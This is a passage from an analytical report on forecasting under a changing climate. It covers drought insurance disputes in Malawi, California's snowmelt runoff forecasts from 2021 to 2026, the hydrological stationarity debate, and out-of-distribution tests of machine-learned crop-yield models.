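Delays are common elsewhere too. *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 drought payouts to African countries. The median time from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, or 68 days excluding countries where the model's estimates had not matched losses on the ground. Of five payouts studied closely, only one led to faster aid than the usual response to a similar crisis.

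Disaster insurance also covers only a fraction of what extreme weather costs Malawi, according to an Oxfam finding that Phiri (2026) reports in *Climate insurance falls short*.

### Letting field reports override the trigger

An automatic trigger avoids slow arguments over losses and lets other companies price the risk. The insurer had passed more than half of its drought risk for 2015/16 to such companies. Germany, one of its main funders, said in November 2016 that it did not want to set a precedent for negotiating payouts when a drought had not met the agreed conditions.

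Although the policy had no review procedure, the insurer amended it after the drought and overrode the original decision. Accounts of how this happened differ. A senior official told Reeves that the insurer's staff had refused to review the decision, so the government had to appeal to the board. In September, a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying that the two sides had agreed on $4 million. The insurer denied negotiating and said it had simply corrected the crop, but it confirmed that it had no set procedure for reviewing a decision.

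A contract could instead state in advance what field evidence triggers a review, who decides, and by when. In May 2016 the official count was more than 300 times the model's estimate, so even a crude rule would have triggered one. Reeves also recommends a separate fund to pay out when the model clearly misses a drought. Eight years after the drought, Ward and colleagues were still urging the insurer to agree on a standard, faster process for handling such mismatches. They also called for an outside review of the model.

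Field reports also have weaknesses. The government takes part in the official count and would gain from a high one, so an independent survey is a safer basis for a payout. A review that can only increase payouts makes the insurance more expensive. If the review can also reduce them, a government could lose money it is relying on in a year like 2021/22, when the field count was lower than the model's estimate.

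A survey of what farmers plant, done before each policy begins, would avoid these disputes. It could have exposed the maize error before the drought. But it would not have revealed that the model left out the effects of heat and food prices, so the insurer would still need a way to act on field reports.

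## California's snowmelt forecasts, 2021 to 2026

California's Department of Water Resources, which forecasts how much water the state's rivers will carry in spring and summer, warned in 2008 that it could no longer rely solely on historical patterns. It was still relying on them heavily in April 2021, when it forecast 5.7 million acre-feet of runoff (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) for the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions, which help supply two-thirds of Californians. Only 3.5 million acre-feet arrived.

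### How Bulletin 120 works

California gets most of its rain and snow in winter but needs most of its water in summer. Mountain snow helps supply that summer water because it usually builds up until about 1 April and then melts into rivers and reservoirs. The state's supply system relies on storing roughly 30 percent of its water as snow, according to the Public Policy Institute of California's *A Whiplash Spring and California's Water Supply*.

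The department publishes its forecasts of April-to-July runoff in Bulletin 120, which comes out every month from February to May. The California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023), an audit ordered by state legislators, explains the method. Forecasters enter the snow, precipitation and runoff measured so far into an equation fitted to past years. For the months still to come they enter estimates, generally historical medians. In simplified form, the equation is

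runoff = a + b × snow + c × precipitation + d × runoff so far,

where a, b, c and d are the numbers that best fit the record. The equation has no term for soil moisture or air temperature. The number b therefore reflects how much of the snow's water reached the rivers in past years, given the soils and temperatures of those years. If less snow falls, which is an input shift, the forecast falls too. If the same snow produces less runoff, which is a relationship change, the forecast is too high.

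Each forecast has a median and an 80 percent prediction range. In March 2021, for example, the median for flow into Lake Shasta was 1.2 million acre-feet and the range was 0.97 to 1.52 million. If the ranges are accurate, runoff falls below them one year in ten and above them one year in ten.

Farmers use the forecasts to decide what to plant, when to irrigate and whether to pump groundwater, and cities use them to decide whether to save water. Some legal duties also depend on them. The auditor examined three federal licences that require hydroelectric dam operators to keep a minimum flow in the river for wildlife. A higher forecast generally means the operator must release more water, and two of the licences refer specifically to the median forecast.

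The median also helps determine the year's official classification in the Sacramento Valley, from "wet" to "critical". This classification sets some of the water quality and flow standards for the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. Two large projects must meet these standards by releasing water from their reservoirs or pumping less from the Delta. One of them, the State Water Project, supplies almost 27 million people and 750,000 acres of farmland.

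The department, however, judged its forecasts by whether runoff fell inside the range. The manager of its forecasting unit told the auditor that evaluating the median alone would be misleading. This is statistically reasonable, but a wide range can contain the actual runoff and still not help much. In February 2021, for example, the range for the San Joaquin Valley covered three classes of water year.

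### The missing runoff of 2021

The department lowered its forecast every month in 2021 but made most of the correction in May, after the melt season had begun. The table shows the auditor's combined figures for the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions. Actual runoff was 3.5 million acre-feet.

| Forecast | Median (million acre-feet) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0 | 100% too high |
| March | 6.0 | 71% too high |
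| April | 5.7 | 63% too high |
| May | 4.0 | 14% too high |

In April, even the bottom of the 80 percent range was 385,000 acre-feet too high. Runoff did not fall inside the range until the May forecast. The three misses were all for the same water, so they are hardly more informative than one miss, which should happen every few years. The size of the error is better evidence that something had changed. Across all the watersheds, the department's median forecasts were off by an average of more than 100 percent in 2021, up from about 20 to 50 percent in each of the previous four years.

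The main surprise in 2021 was how little snowmelt reached the rivers. On 1 April the snowpack was 60 percent of average, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Water Year 2021* (2021). But the major rivers of the Central Valley carried only about as much water as in 2014 and 2015, when the snowpack was 25 and 5 percent of average. The previous year had also been warm and dry, so the parched soil absorbed much of the melt, and more was lost to the warm, dry air. The manager of the department's hydrology section told the auditor that wildfires had also dried the soil and cleared vegetation.

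Dry soil causes the largest percentage errors in forecasts when there is little snow, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a basin's snow normally holds 20 inches of water, of which the soil takes 5 and the river gets 15. If drier soil takes 8 inches, the river gets 12, and a forecast that assumes normal soil is 25 percent too high. In a year when the snow holds only 12 inches of water, the same assumption gives a forecast of 7 inches, but the river gets 4, so the forecast is 75 percent too high. Droughts tend to bring thin snow and dry soil together, so the equation was likely to fail when water was scarcest.

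At least one district lost water because of the error. The El Dorado Irrigation District's dam licence sets its minimum river flow by the department's monthly medians. Because the April median was too high, the district had to let through water it could otherwise have stored. Its director of operations put the loss at 925 acre-feet, about as much as 2,750 households use in a year.

The error did not affect the official classification for the Sacramento Valley. The classification also depends on the previous year, which had been dry, and the department had already put 2021 in the lowest class, "critical", in February, so lower forecasts could not change it. The auditor warned that in other circumstances an error of this size could have put the year in too wet a class. The two projects might then have had to release more water from their reservoirs during a drought, or pump less from the Delta.

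### Thirteen years of warnings

The department had known about the problem since at least October 2008, when it reported that climate change was already altering rain and runoff. It concluded that forecasters would have to recalibrate their models more often and develop new tools. In 2010 it hired the US Geological Survey to build new forecasting models for selected watersheds. It gave up on them in April 2019 because they were taking too long to develop and were too complex to run and update.

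From 2013 the department also helped pay for flights that measure the water in mountain snow. Some local agencies could use these measurements directly or check their models against them. The department's equation could not take them as input, so staff adjusted the snow figures by hand.

In a 2018 presentation, the department noted that its errors had grown in most river basins between 1997 and 2018 and said that climate change might be the cause. It adjusted its equations afterward, apparently only once, but the auditor found no regular process for acting on such findings.

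The last warning came in March 2021. The department's staff emailed the California Nevada River Forecast Center (CNRFC), a field office of the National Weather Service, to ask why its forecasts were so much lower than the department's. CNRFC staff replied that the likely reason was the abnormally dry soil, which their model took into account. The department tried to include soil moisture in its own forecast but struggled, probably because its model was not designed for it.

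Adopting the federal forecast would have reduced the error but not removed it. The centre also overestimated the 2021 runoff, though it lowered its forecasts much faster. From 2017 to 2021, its February forecasts were about as inaccurate as the department's. Its forecasts after February were better, most clearly in dry years. The Turlock Irrigation District, whose model also uses this kind of data, was not consistently more accurate than the department. Five years and two comparisons are too few to show that a particular model is better, but they suggest that knowing the state of the soil is most useful in a drought.

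The department rejected the auditor's conclusion that it had been slow to respond. It pointed out that it had set up a climate programme in 2008 and won 14 awards for its climate work since 2012. It also argued that new tools take years to become reliable enough for routine use. The manager of the forecasting unit said that his staff had worked tirelessly on the Geological Survey models. The department's director, Karla Nemeth, wrote that "no amount of paperwork will solve the challenges of climate change", but she accepted the recommendation to set up a formal process for evaluating forecasts.

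The auditor replied that the department had made only one formal attempt to adopt a new model before 2021. Both accounts can be true. The failed project shows that the department was trying but had no fallback when the project ended. In March 2021, once the federal centre had explained why its numbers were lower, the department could have taken the simpler step of lowering the bottom of its forecast range, even if it could not calculate exactly how much water the soil would absorb.

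### Repairs since 2021

The department's quickest fix was to discard old data. Between June 2021 and February 2022, it replaced the 50-year record used for its equations (1966 to 2015) with a 30-year record (1991 to 2020). This moved the middle of the window forward by 15 years but added no information about the soil.

Other parts of the department's work relied on even older data. When planning for Lake Oroville, the State Water Project's largest reservoir, it estimated inflows partly from records for 1962 to 2002. The auditor noted that runoff in that period was roughly 20 percent higher than in the most recent ten years.

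In 2023 the department completed a plan to move to models that simulate how snow builds up and melts. It aimed to use them for its forecasts by the 2025 water year (October 2024 through September 2025). The auditor objected that the plan included no accuracy standard for the new model to meet before it replaced the old one.

*DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California* (Nemeth, 2026) reported that by March 2026 forecasters had started using weather outlooks for six to ten days ahead. In important watersheds they also had iSnobal, a computer model that tracks the physical state of the snow and shows where it has become warm enough to melt. Aircraft measured the snow to correct the model, but only "as funds allow". A new tool estimated soil moisture from the few sensors in the Sierra Nevada. Forecasters could also compare runoff forecasts from federal, private and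 academic groups on one screen, so they would see a disagreement like the one in March 2021 without exchanging emails.

The forecasts still depended on past weather data for most of the season. For the bulletin of 1 March 2026, the California Department of Water Resources (2026) combined three days of new measurements with up to ten days of weather forecasts. After that, it assumed "median climatology", meaning typical weather based on past years. The same bulletin reported that federal outlooks favoured a warm, dry March and spring.

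One reason not to build the federal outlooks into the forecast was that the department's 2021 report had described their historical skill at predicting winter precipitation as minimal. If nobody can predict precipitation, the historical median is a sensible guess. For temperature, however, steady warming makes the historical median too cool on average. In a basin that depends on snow, that error affects how much water is left to melt after 1 April.

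### The record-hot March of 2026

Nemeth saw a "striking resemblance" between March 2026 and March 2021. Both months were warm and sunny, and the snowpack was about half of average in both years, but for different reasons. The 2021 water year was the second driest on record for statewide precipitation. In 2026, precipitation was close to average, but much of it fell as rain, as forecasting manager Andy Reising explained in the Association of California Water Agencies' *Dry March Leaves No Measurable Snow for April Survey*. Most major rivers had carried more water than usual between October and February, which suggests the soil was much wetter than in 2021.

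The 1 March forecast put April-to-July runoff at 9.3 million acre-feet, or 67 percent of average. The department issued it on 9 March, after 18 percent of the peak snowpack had melted. The heat continued. Between 20 February and 30 March, the statewide snowpack fell from 75 percent of average to 18 percent, according to CNRFC's *Water Resources Update* (2026) of 31 March. Only 2015 had a smaller snowpack. The centre's forecaster, Pete Fickenscher, noted that climate models strongly indicated a dry April and concluded that, barring an extreme anomaly, the year's water supply was "pretty much set".

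In April, precipitation was more than twice the average along much of the Sierra Nevada, according to CNRFC's *Water Resources Update* (2026) of 28 April. At Fresh Pond, a rain gauge in the American River basin, March brought 1 percent of its average precipitation and April brought 251 percent, according to the American River Group (2026), which advises on the river's dams. Together, the two months brought 72 percent of their combined average. A forecaster who assumed on 1 March that both months would be typical would have been badly wrong about each month but less wrong about the total.

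The rain did not make up for the missing snow, and on 27 April the snowpack was still only 22 percent of normal. The centre had raised its forecasts of April-to-July runoff since mid-March, with the largest increases in the basins that got the heaviest rain, but it still expected runoff to be much below normal in most places.

The California Department of Water Resources' summary of the year, *California Hydrology Update* (2026), gives no statewide April-to-July total to compare with the forecast of 9.3 million acre-feet, but figures for single rivers allow a partial check. On 1 March, the department forecast that Lake Shasta would receive 72 percent of its average inflow for those months. CNRFC's *Raw ESP Water Supply Forecast* (2026) of 11 May combines measured flow in April and early May with projections for the rest of the season. Its monthly figures add up to 1.09 million acre-feet,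 or 64 percent of the April-to-July mean. The projections seem to have been accurate, because the American River Group's inflow figures up to 14 July are within 1 percent of what they imply. On this evidence, the March forecast for Shasta was about 12 percent too high.

Forecasts for the San Joaquin River's whole water year are available from before and after the heat. The March figures come from the San Joaquin River Restoration Program (SJRRP, 2026), and the May figures come from its later allocation document (SJRRP, 2026). All figures are in thousands of acre-feet, and the average year has 1,830.

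| Forecast | Bottom of 80% range | Median | Top of 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, 1 March | 1,250 | 1,645 | 2,270 |
| Federal, 12 March | 1,440 | 1,650 | 1,940 |
| State, 12 May | 1,345 | 1,440 | 1,640 |
| Federal, 14 May | 1,490 | 1,510 | 1,560 |

The state's median fell by 12 percent and the federal one by 8 percent. Both May medians were well inside the range the state had forecast on 1 March, so the hot March did not cause a surprise like the one in 2021. The state had also reacted faster this time, cutting its median to 1,525 by 10 March, while the federal forecast was still 1,650 two days later.

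The May forecasts show a limit of comparing several models. The state's median was below the entire federal range, so a user could see that the forecasters disagreed but not which was right. The federal range was only 70,000 acre-feet wide, less than a quarter as wide as the state's.

A forecast of the whole year's runoff can miss a change in timing. On 1 March the department expected the year's runoff to be 91 percent of average statewide, and in late April the federal centre projected the same percentage for a group of Central Valley rivers. Both totals included a great deal of water that had run off early. On the Tuolumne River, flow from October to February was 117 percent of average. By the end of July the total since October was only 75 percent of the mean, and flow in July alone was 25 percent, according to the *Hydrological Conditions Report* by Barry, Stewart and Walters (2026) for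 San Francisco's water utility.

Nemeth explained that large reservoirs such as Shasta and Oroville cannot keep much early runoff, because in early spring they must leave room for a possible flood. As the melt moves earlier, the same annual runoff provides less water for summer. This loss is partly visible in a forecast for April to July but not in one for the whole year.

The California Department of Water Resources was cautious about promising water in 2026. It kept the State Water Project's allocation at 30 percent of what customers had requested until the April storms, then raised it to 45 percent, according to its *State Water Project Allocation Increases Heading into Summer Months*. By then Lake Oroville was 99 percent full. Being cautious keeps the department from promising water it cannot deliver, but a farmer who has already decided what to plant may get little benefit from extra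 water in spring.

The department's April 2021 forecast overestimated runoff in the Sacramento region by 68 percent. The 2026 error for Shasta was much smaller, but 2026 was a milder test because the soil had probably been wetter than in 2021 and heavy April rain made up for part of the dry March. The repairs have not yet been tested in a second consecutive dry year.

### The dispute over stationarity

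Hydrologists had been arguing since 2008 about how far to trust old records. In *Stationarity Is Dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that planners should stop assuming stationarity by default, because warming was changing precipitation, snowmelt and river flow too much to ignore. They recommended models whose probabilities change over time, based on climate projections as well as past measurements.

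Matalas (2012) objected in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* that river flows tend to persist from year to year, and that a stationary process with this persistence can move in one direction for decades and then turn back. A planner who mistakes such a swing for a trend and extends it into the future may add more error than they remove, as in the earlier example of a line fitted to data without a trend.

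Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) took the objection further in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*. Every model makes errors, and a forecaster can estimate their size only by assuming that something about them stays the same. Even a model with a changing average therefore contains a stationary part. They also argued that some mechanisms in river basins do not change and that past data are needed to identify them. Making a model nonstationary without good reason can worsen its predictions.

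Milly and colleagues answered their critics in 2015, in *On Critiques of "Stationarity Is Dead"*. They accepted some points and tried to clear up misunderstandings, but maintained that stationarity should not be the default. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether planners should have to justify assuming a stable climate, as Milly and colleagues argue, or justify adding a trend, as their critics argue.

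None of these papers is about the 2021 forecast, but Milly and colleagues would probably have advised the department to replace its equation, which assumed that past relations between snow and runoff would hold, with a model that represented warmer air and drier soil. The department had reached a similar conclusion itself in 2008.

Matalas, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would probably have warned against fitting a downward trend to runoff per inch of snow and extending it to 2021. California's weather varies so much that a trend fitted to recent years would have depended heavily on its starting year. The 2017 water year, for example, was the second wettest on record for precipitation, and 2019 was also wetter than normal. The three researchers would probably have advised keeping the long record and publishing a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

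Both sides could have supported adding soil moisture to the forecast models. Dry soil absorbs water before it lets any run off. In 2021 the soil's dryness changed but this mechanism did not, so a model that tracked soil moisture would have faced mostly an input shift. A seasonal forecaster can measure or estimate soil moisture in March and doesn't need to extrapolate a trend. The dispute matters much more for someone designing a dam to last until 2100, who can't measure future soil moisture.

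The two sides would disagree more about the department's decision to discard older data. The shorter window removed years from a cooler climate, as Milly and colleagues might have wished, but it also removed 1977, the state's driest year on record for runoff. Like 2014 and 2021, 1977 was a second dry year in a row, and there are few such years to learn from. A forecaster who tracks temperature and soil moisture could keep 1977, because the model could allow for that year's cooler weather.

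The record heat of March 2026 was hard to anticipate from a median of past temperatures. For April's rain, the historical median was much too low, but it was still closer than the climate models' dry outlook. A forecaster could therefore reasonably adjust temperatures for warming while still taking the odds of rain from the long historical record.

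## Machine-learned crop models tested on unfamiliar weather

The French, Malawian and Californian forecasts came from regressions, fairly simple crop models and expert judgement. Newer crop models learn more complicated patterns from weather records and satellite images, and researchers report good accuracy for many of them. But that accuracy is a poor guide to performance in a warming climate unless the test data differ from the training data in the way future seasons will. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 used harder tests than usual, and some also tried remedies.

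### Random and forward splits

Researchers test a model by training it on part of the data and comparing its predictions with the outcomes in the rest. In a random split, they choose the test records at random. If a drought hits 40 counties and four of them land in the test set, the model can learn how much damage that drought did from the yields of the other 36. A forecaster facing a new drought doesn't have any of its yields to learn from. A forward split is closer to the forecaster's situation, because the model trains only on earlier years and has to predict later ones.

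Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, ran both kinds of test on the US drought of 2012, which cut the country's maize yields by about 13 percent. They measured accuracy with R-squared:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Gupta and colleagues trained a Lasso regression, a linear model that drops less useful inputs, on 80 percent of the 2012 county records and tested it on the other 20 percent. It scored 0.79, with a typical error of 19 bushels per acre. When they trained a Lasso model on records from 1980 to 2011 and tested it on 2012, the score fell to 0.41 and the typical error rose to 31 bushels.

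A random split can also favour the wrong model. Baatz (2025), in *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, trained many versions of four kinds of model, two tree-based and two neural networks, on wheat yields from German districts. Baatz tested them on a random tenth of the records from 2000 to 2022, and separately on two whole years left out of training, 2004 (high yields) and 2018 (low yields). All four kinds had positive scores on the random sample, but each included versions with negative scores on the left-out years. Among the neural networks, versions that did better on the random sample tended to do worse on the left-out years. Few models of any kind beat a reference model whose only input was each district's average yield.

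Baatz used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, to estimate how much each weather variable mattered. These estimates did not reveal the failures, because models that failed on the missing years still produced plausible-looking estimates, often with large values for a few variables.

The German test holds out all of 2004 and 2018 but trains on years before and after them, so it is not a forward split. It measures how well models handle an unusual season in a familiar climate. The same is true of the whole-year test of the random forest for French wheat.

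### Why tree-based models stop at the edge of their data

A decision tree sorts records into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a season had more than nine days above 35°C. It then predicts the average outcome of the training records in a new record's group. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so a tree can't predict a yield below the worst one in its training data. A random forest has the same limit, because it averages the predictions of many trees.

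Suppose the training data contain six seasons, with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hot days. The yield is 10 tonnes per hectare without hot days, and each hot day reduces it by 0.3 tonnes. The table compares a tree that puts each season in its own group with a straight line fitted to the same data. The last two columns show the actual yield if the damage per hot day stays the same, and if it doubles after the tenth hot day.

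| Hot days | Tree | Straight line | Actual yield, same damage per day | Actual yield, damage doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 15 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The decision tree puts every season with more than nine hot days in the same group, so its error grows as such seasons get hotter. The linear model is right only if each additional hot day does the same damage, which the training data can't show.

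Boosted trees add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Their sum can fall somewhat outside the range of past yields, but it stays constant once the number of hot days passes the highest threshold in the trees. Many neural networks compute functions made of straight-line pieces, so their predictions follow a straight line far outside the training data. They can predict a record loss, but the slope of that line depends on what the network learned from its few most extreme examples.

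In the 2012 drought, the dryness of the air was far outside its usual range. The table shows the R-squared of four models that Gupta and colleagues trained on earlier harvests. The models in the second column used only two weather measures: vapour pressure deficit (how much more water vapour the air could hold) and the amount of water the weather could draw from soil and plants.

| Model | All 16 weather measures | Two measures |
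|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Boosted trees | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Lasso | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| VITA, a neural network | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The tree-based models did worse than most of the linear ones, as the example would suggest. The forest's predictions were off by an average of 19 bushels per acre in one direction, compared with 3 for Lasso. Without this offset, the forest's score would have been about 0.36, not far below Lasso's. But a model that can't predict a large enough loss should overestimate yields, and by the paper's definition of bias, the forest underestimated them. The reported sign may be wrong, or the forest may have grouped 2012 with droughts in the 1980s, when yields were lower even in good years. The experiment therefore doesn't establish why the tree-based models did badly in this drought.

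Being linear was no guarantee of success. Extreme Lasso, a variant that gives large errors more weight, scored only 0.05 with all 16 measures.

VITA's lead needs some qualification too. Before it was trained to predict yields, it was trained on weather records from 1984 to 2022, which include the drought and the ten years after it. The other models had no such pretraining. All the models also received the season's weather up to 6 November, so they were estimating a harvest that was largely over.

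R-squared understates the drought's effect on the models' accuracy. Lasso's R-squared was about the same in 2012, the drought year, as in 2013, a normal year. But R-squared compares a model with simply predicting the average yield for every county, and that was less accurate in the drought because yields differed more between counties. In bushels per acre, the typical errors of both Lasso and VITA were about a third larger in 2012 than in 2013.

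Gupta and colleagues also improved the Lasso model by adding actual 2012 yields from 20 counties to its training data and giving them extra weight. This resembles using early harvest reports, which could have corrected the French forecasts of 2016. Counties chosen at random helped more than counties chosen to cover the full range of air dryness. But finding the best number of counties required the yields of all the others, which a forecaster would not yet have.

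### Tests in other regions

Researchers can also test a model in unfamiliar conditions by applying it to a different place. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data*, Chakravarty (2025) tested two deep neural networks on maize and soybean yields from about 1,200 US counties between 2017 and 2022. GNN-RNN combines several years of weather with information from neighbouring counties, while MMST-ViT combines weather with satellite images.

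Chakravarty divided the counties into seven farming regions and trained the networks on some regions to predict another. Many of these tests gave a negative R-squared, which means that predicting the region's average yield would have been more accurate. The table shows the typical error for 2022, in bushels per acre, when the training data came from the test region and from three other regions.

| Crop and test region | GNN-RNN, same region | GNN-RNN, other regions | MMST-ViT, same region | MMST-ViT, other regions |
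|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, Eastern Uplands | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Soybean, Heartland | 6.2 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| Soybean, Northern Great Plains | 7.1 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Maize, Eastern Uplands | 26.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 30.9 |
| Maize, Heartland | 22.7 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 34.9 |
| Maize, Northern Great Plains | 21.7 | 32.1 | 43.6 | 50.3 |

MMST-ViT usually lost less accuracy than GNN-RNN when tested in other regions, but mainly because it was less accurate to begin with. GNN-RNN had the smaller error in every transfer.

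The hardest region was the Prairie Gateway, a semi-arid part of the plains. A GNN-RNN trained on the Heartland had a typical maize error of 56 bushels there, while one trained on the Prairie Gateway and tested on the Heartland had an error of 33. Even a network both trained and tested on the Prairie Gateway had an error of 43. Chakravarty's explanations include sparse yield records and irrigation, which is missing from the data. An irrigated field can have a good harvest in weather that would ruin an unirrigated one, so for these networks the move involved a relationship change as well as an input shift. *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction* (Chakravarty, 2026), a later version of the study, also found that how well a model transfers between two regions depends on the direction.

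These results are weak evidence about how the models would perform under steady drift. Fifty years of warming won't give the Heartland the Prairie Gateway's soils or irrigation systems. A test in another region is informative about the future only if the two regions differ in the same way that the future will differ from the present.

Chakravarty's forward test is closer to the problem, and accuracy fell only moderately in it. But it covers only 2022, after at most five years of training data. In the earlier worked example, one year of warming is a twentieth of the normal variation between years. Predicting one year ahead therefore mostly tests whether a model can handle new weather, and the effect of drift is too small to see. A forward split has to cover decades to measure that effect.

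### Synthetic extremes

If the training data contain too few extreme seasons, researchers can try to generate more examples of them. Temraz and Keane (2025) did this in *Augmenting The Weather* for grass growth on Irish dairy farms, which feed their cows mainly on pasture. They trained models on records from 2013 to 2016 and tested them on 2018, which had a cold March, a hot and dry July and a cold October.

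Their method first labels a record as extreme if its weather was more than two standard deviations from normal. About 10 percent of the 36,529 training records qualified. It then looks for pairs of similar records, one normal and one extreme. For example, one farm might have had strong growth in a rainy July and almost none in a dry one. For a second farm with a similar rainy July, the method creates an artificial dry July by copying the lack of rain and the poor growth from the first farm and keeping the second farm's other details. Finally, it uses an established technique called SMOTE to fill in points between these artificial records until extreme records are as common as normal ones.

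The predictions came from k-nearest neighbours, a model that averages the outcomes of the most similar records in the training data. Like a decision tree, it can't predict anything outside the range of those outcomes. The table shows its average error in kilograms of dry grass per hectare per day, with the new method and with Geometric SMOTE, an existing alternative. Temraz and Keane repeated the test after removing all but 200 of the real extreme records, to imitate a place where extremes have been rarer.

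| Month in 2018 | Real extreme records | No synthetic data | Geometric SMOTE | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 3,810 | 44.7 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| July | 3,810 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 26.5 |
| October | 3,810 | 33.8 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| March | 200 | 38.6 | 29.3 | 24.9 |
| July | 200 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 20.8 |
| October | 200 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 16.0 |

With all the real records, the new method reduced the error by 17 to 29 percent, but the existing method, Geometric SMOTE, reduced it more in all three months. The new method did better when real extremes were scarce. It was also more reliable, since Geometric SMOTE raised the March error to 73 when there were 1,800 real extremes. Neither method made a difference in months with normal weather.

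When no synthetic data was added, removing 95 percent of the real extremes improved the predictions in all three months, which counts against the explanation that the model lacked extreme examples. The full data set gave the largest error of the 12 versions that Temraz and Keane tried, so the gains measured against it may be somewhat overstated.

The test year came after the training data, but only by two years. Two of the three test months were unusually cold, and the new method's percentage gain was smallest in the hot one. The synthetic records recombine values from past extremes, so they can show what a drought already on record might do to another farm, but they contain no heat beyond the hottest weather in the data. A model will increasingly lack examples of such heat as the climate warms.

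### Weather measures that hold up over decades

*A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure* (Sweet, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a learned model can keep working for decades. The researchers looked for a small set of weather measures, or "drivers", that predicted crop failure equally well in different periods. The idea is that a real cause of crop failure should keep its effect when conditions change, while an accidental correlation may not.

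Sweet and colleagues used two crop models, LPJmL and pDSSAT, to simulate US maize yields under the actual daily weather of 1902 to 2016, because real yield records over that period would mix the effects of weather with those of changes in farming. They trained on the seasons up to 1937 and tested on the following 79. They counted a yield as a failure if it was below the worst tenth of the training years at the same location.

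Each season came with 330 daily values for ten weather variables, or 3,300 numbers. To reduce these to ten drivers, the method

1. generates 100 pools of candidate measures, such as average rainfall or the number of hot days over a randomly chosen stretch of the season;
2. picks ten candidates from each pool by how well they help predict blocks of consecutive years left out of training;
3. groups similar candidates from all the pools and turns the ten largest groups into drivers.

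A logistic regression then uses the ten drivers to estimate the probability of failure. In the later years, the correlation between the predicted and simulated share of locations with a failure was 0.84 for pDSSAT and 0.76 for LPJmL. In southern areas excluded from the training data, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.87. For pDSSAT, accuracy did not decline over the decades.

The advantage over ordinary weather measures was smaller than these figures suggest. Sweet and colleagues compared the drivers with standard sets of monthly, quarterly or seasonal averages, some with measures of extremes added. One of their scores, the ROC AUC, is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen normal season. The drivers scored 0.84 for both crop models, while the best standard sets scored 0.79 for pDSSAT and 0.82 for LPJmL. The comparison is demanding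 because a forecaster may not have chosen the standard set with the best test score in advance, but the scores also show that ordinary averages already worked fairly well.

Because Sweet and colleagues knew which variables each crop model used, they could check whether the method had found real causes. Neither model takes humidity as an input, although simulated failures often came in dry weather. In 100 repeats for pDSSAT, the final drivers never included a variable that the model didn't use. But when they first removed slow trends from the yields, the method selected a measure of humidity as a pDSSAT driver in 97 of the 100 repeats. Selecting candidates with random splits instead of blocks of years brought in the largest number of irrelevant variables, although it made predictions only slightly worse.

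The simulations left out changes in crop varieties and farming methods, and sowing dates stayed the same from year to year. The relationship between weather and yield was therefore fixed, and the test was almost entirely of input shift. Simulated yields fell until the late 1930s as growing seasons warmed, then recovered as the seasons cooled, so the test did not cover steady warming and the training data already contained some hot years. The variety of locations also helped, because a season that was the hottest on record in one place was usually similar to an earlier season somewhere else.

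High correlations can also hide the kind of error that drift causes. A model that predicts 5 percentage points too few failures every year has the same correlation as one that is exactly right. Scores that penalise wrong probabilities, such as the Brier score, are more informative. The drivers' Brier score was only slightly better than that of the best standard set (0.056 against 0.059 for pDSSAT, where lower is better).

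Sweet and colleagues then applied the method to real yields from 551 mostly rain-fed US counties, training on 1983 to 2007 and testing on 2008 to 2017. Four drivers based on rain, heat and dry air gave a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and actual share of counties with a failure, and the model captured the 2012 drought well. But with only ten test years, one severe drought can account for much of the correlation. The team had also subtracted a five-year moving average from the yields, which removes most slow drift before training.

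### Physical knowledge

Climate models calculate how the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gases, so they don't need past examples of a warmer climate. Lobell and Di Tommaso compared simulated and observed climate trends on cropland. They estimated that climate trends have lowered current yields by about 10 percent for wheat, 4 percent for maize and 13 percent for barley. Using the simulated trends would have given almost the same total loss.

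The two large misses, on US warming and on drying elsewhere, show that an accurate global total can hide regional errors. Dwyer reports that many maize areas in the European Union, China, Argentina and Africa dried faster than in any of the climate models. Even a planner who used the models' full spread as a prediction range would have underestimated the drying in those areas.

The comparison also provides little evidence of how accurately crop models respond to weather. In an example Lobell gave Dwyer, a region has warmed by 1°C and the crop model puts the loss at 5 percent per degree, so the estimated loss is 5 percent. An error in the crop model would carry over into this estimate, because the loss is calculated rather than measured. Corey Lesk, a climate scientist at Dartmouth College, told Dwyer that the study was behind on recent research into how soil moisture affects crops. According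 to Stanford University's *Rising heat and dry air cut global crop yields* (2025), Lobell thinks that climate science has anticipated the effects on the main grains remarkably well but has blind spots in less-studied crops such as coffee, cocoa, oranges and olives.

Baatz and Chakravarty both recommend hybrid models, which combine physical or biological knowledge with machine learning, but neither tested one. Sweet and colleagues note that hybrids can help with unfamiliar conditions but can make predictions worse if the built-in knowledge is wrong. For example, the crop model that overestimated the 2016 French harvest left out disease and waterlogging, and a hybrid built on it could have left them out too.

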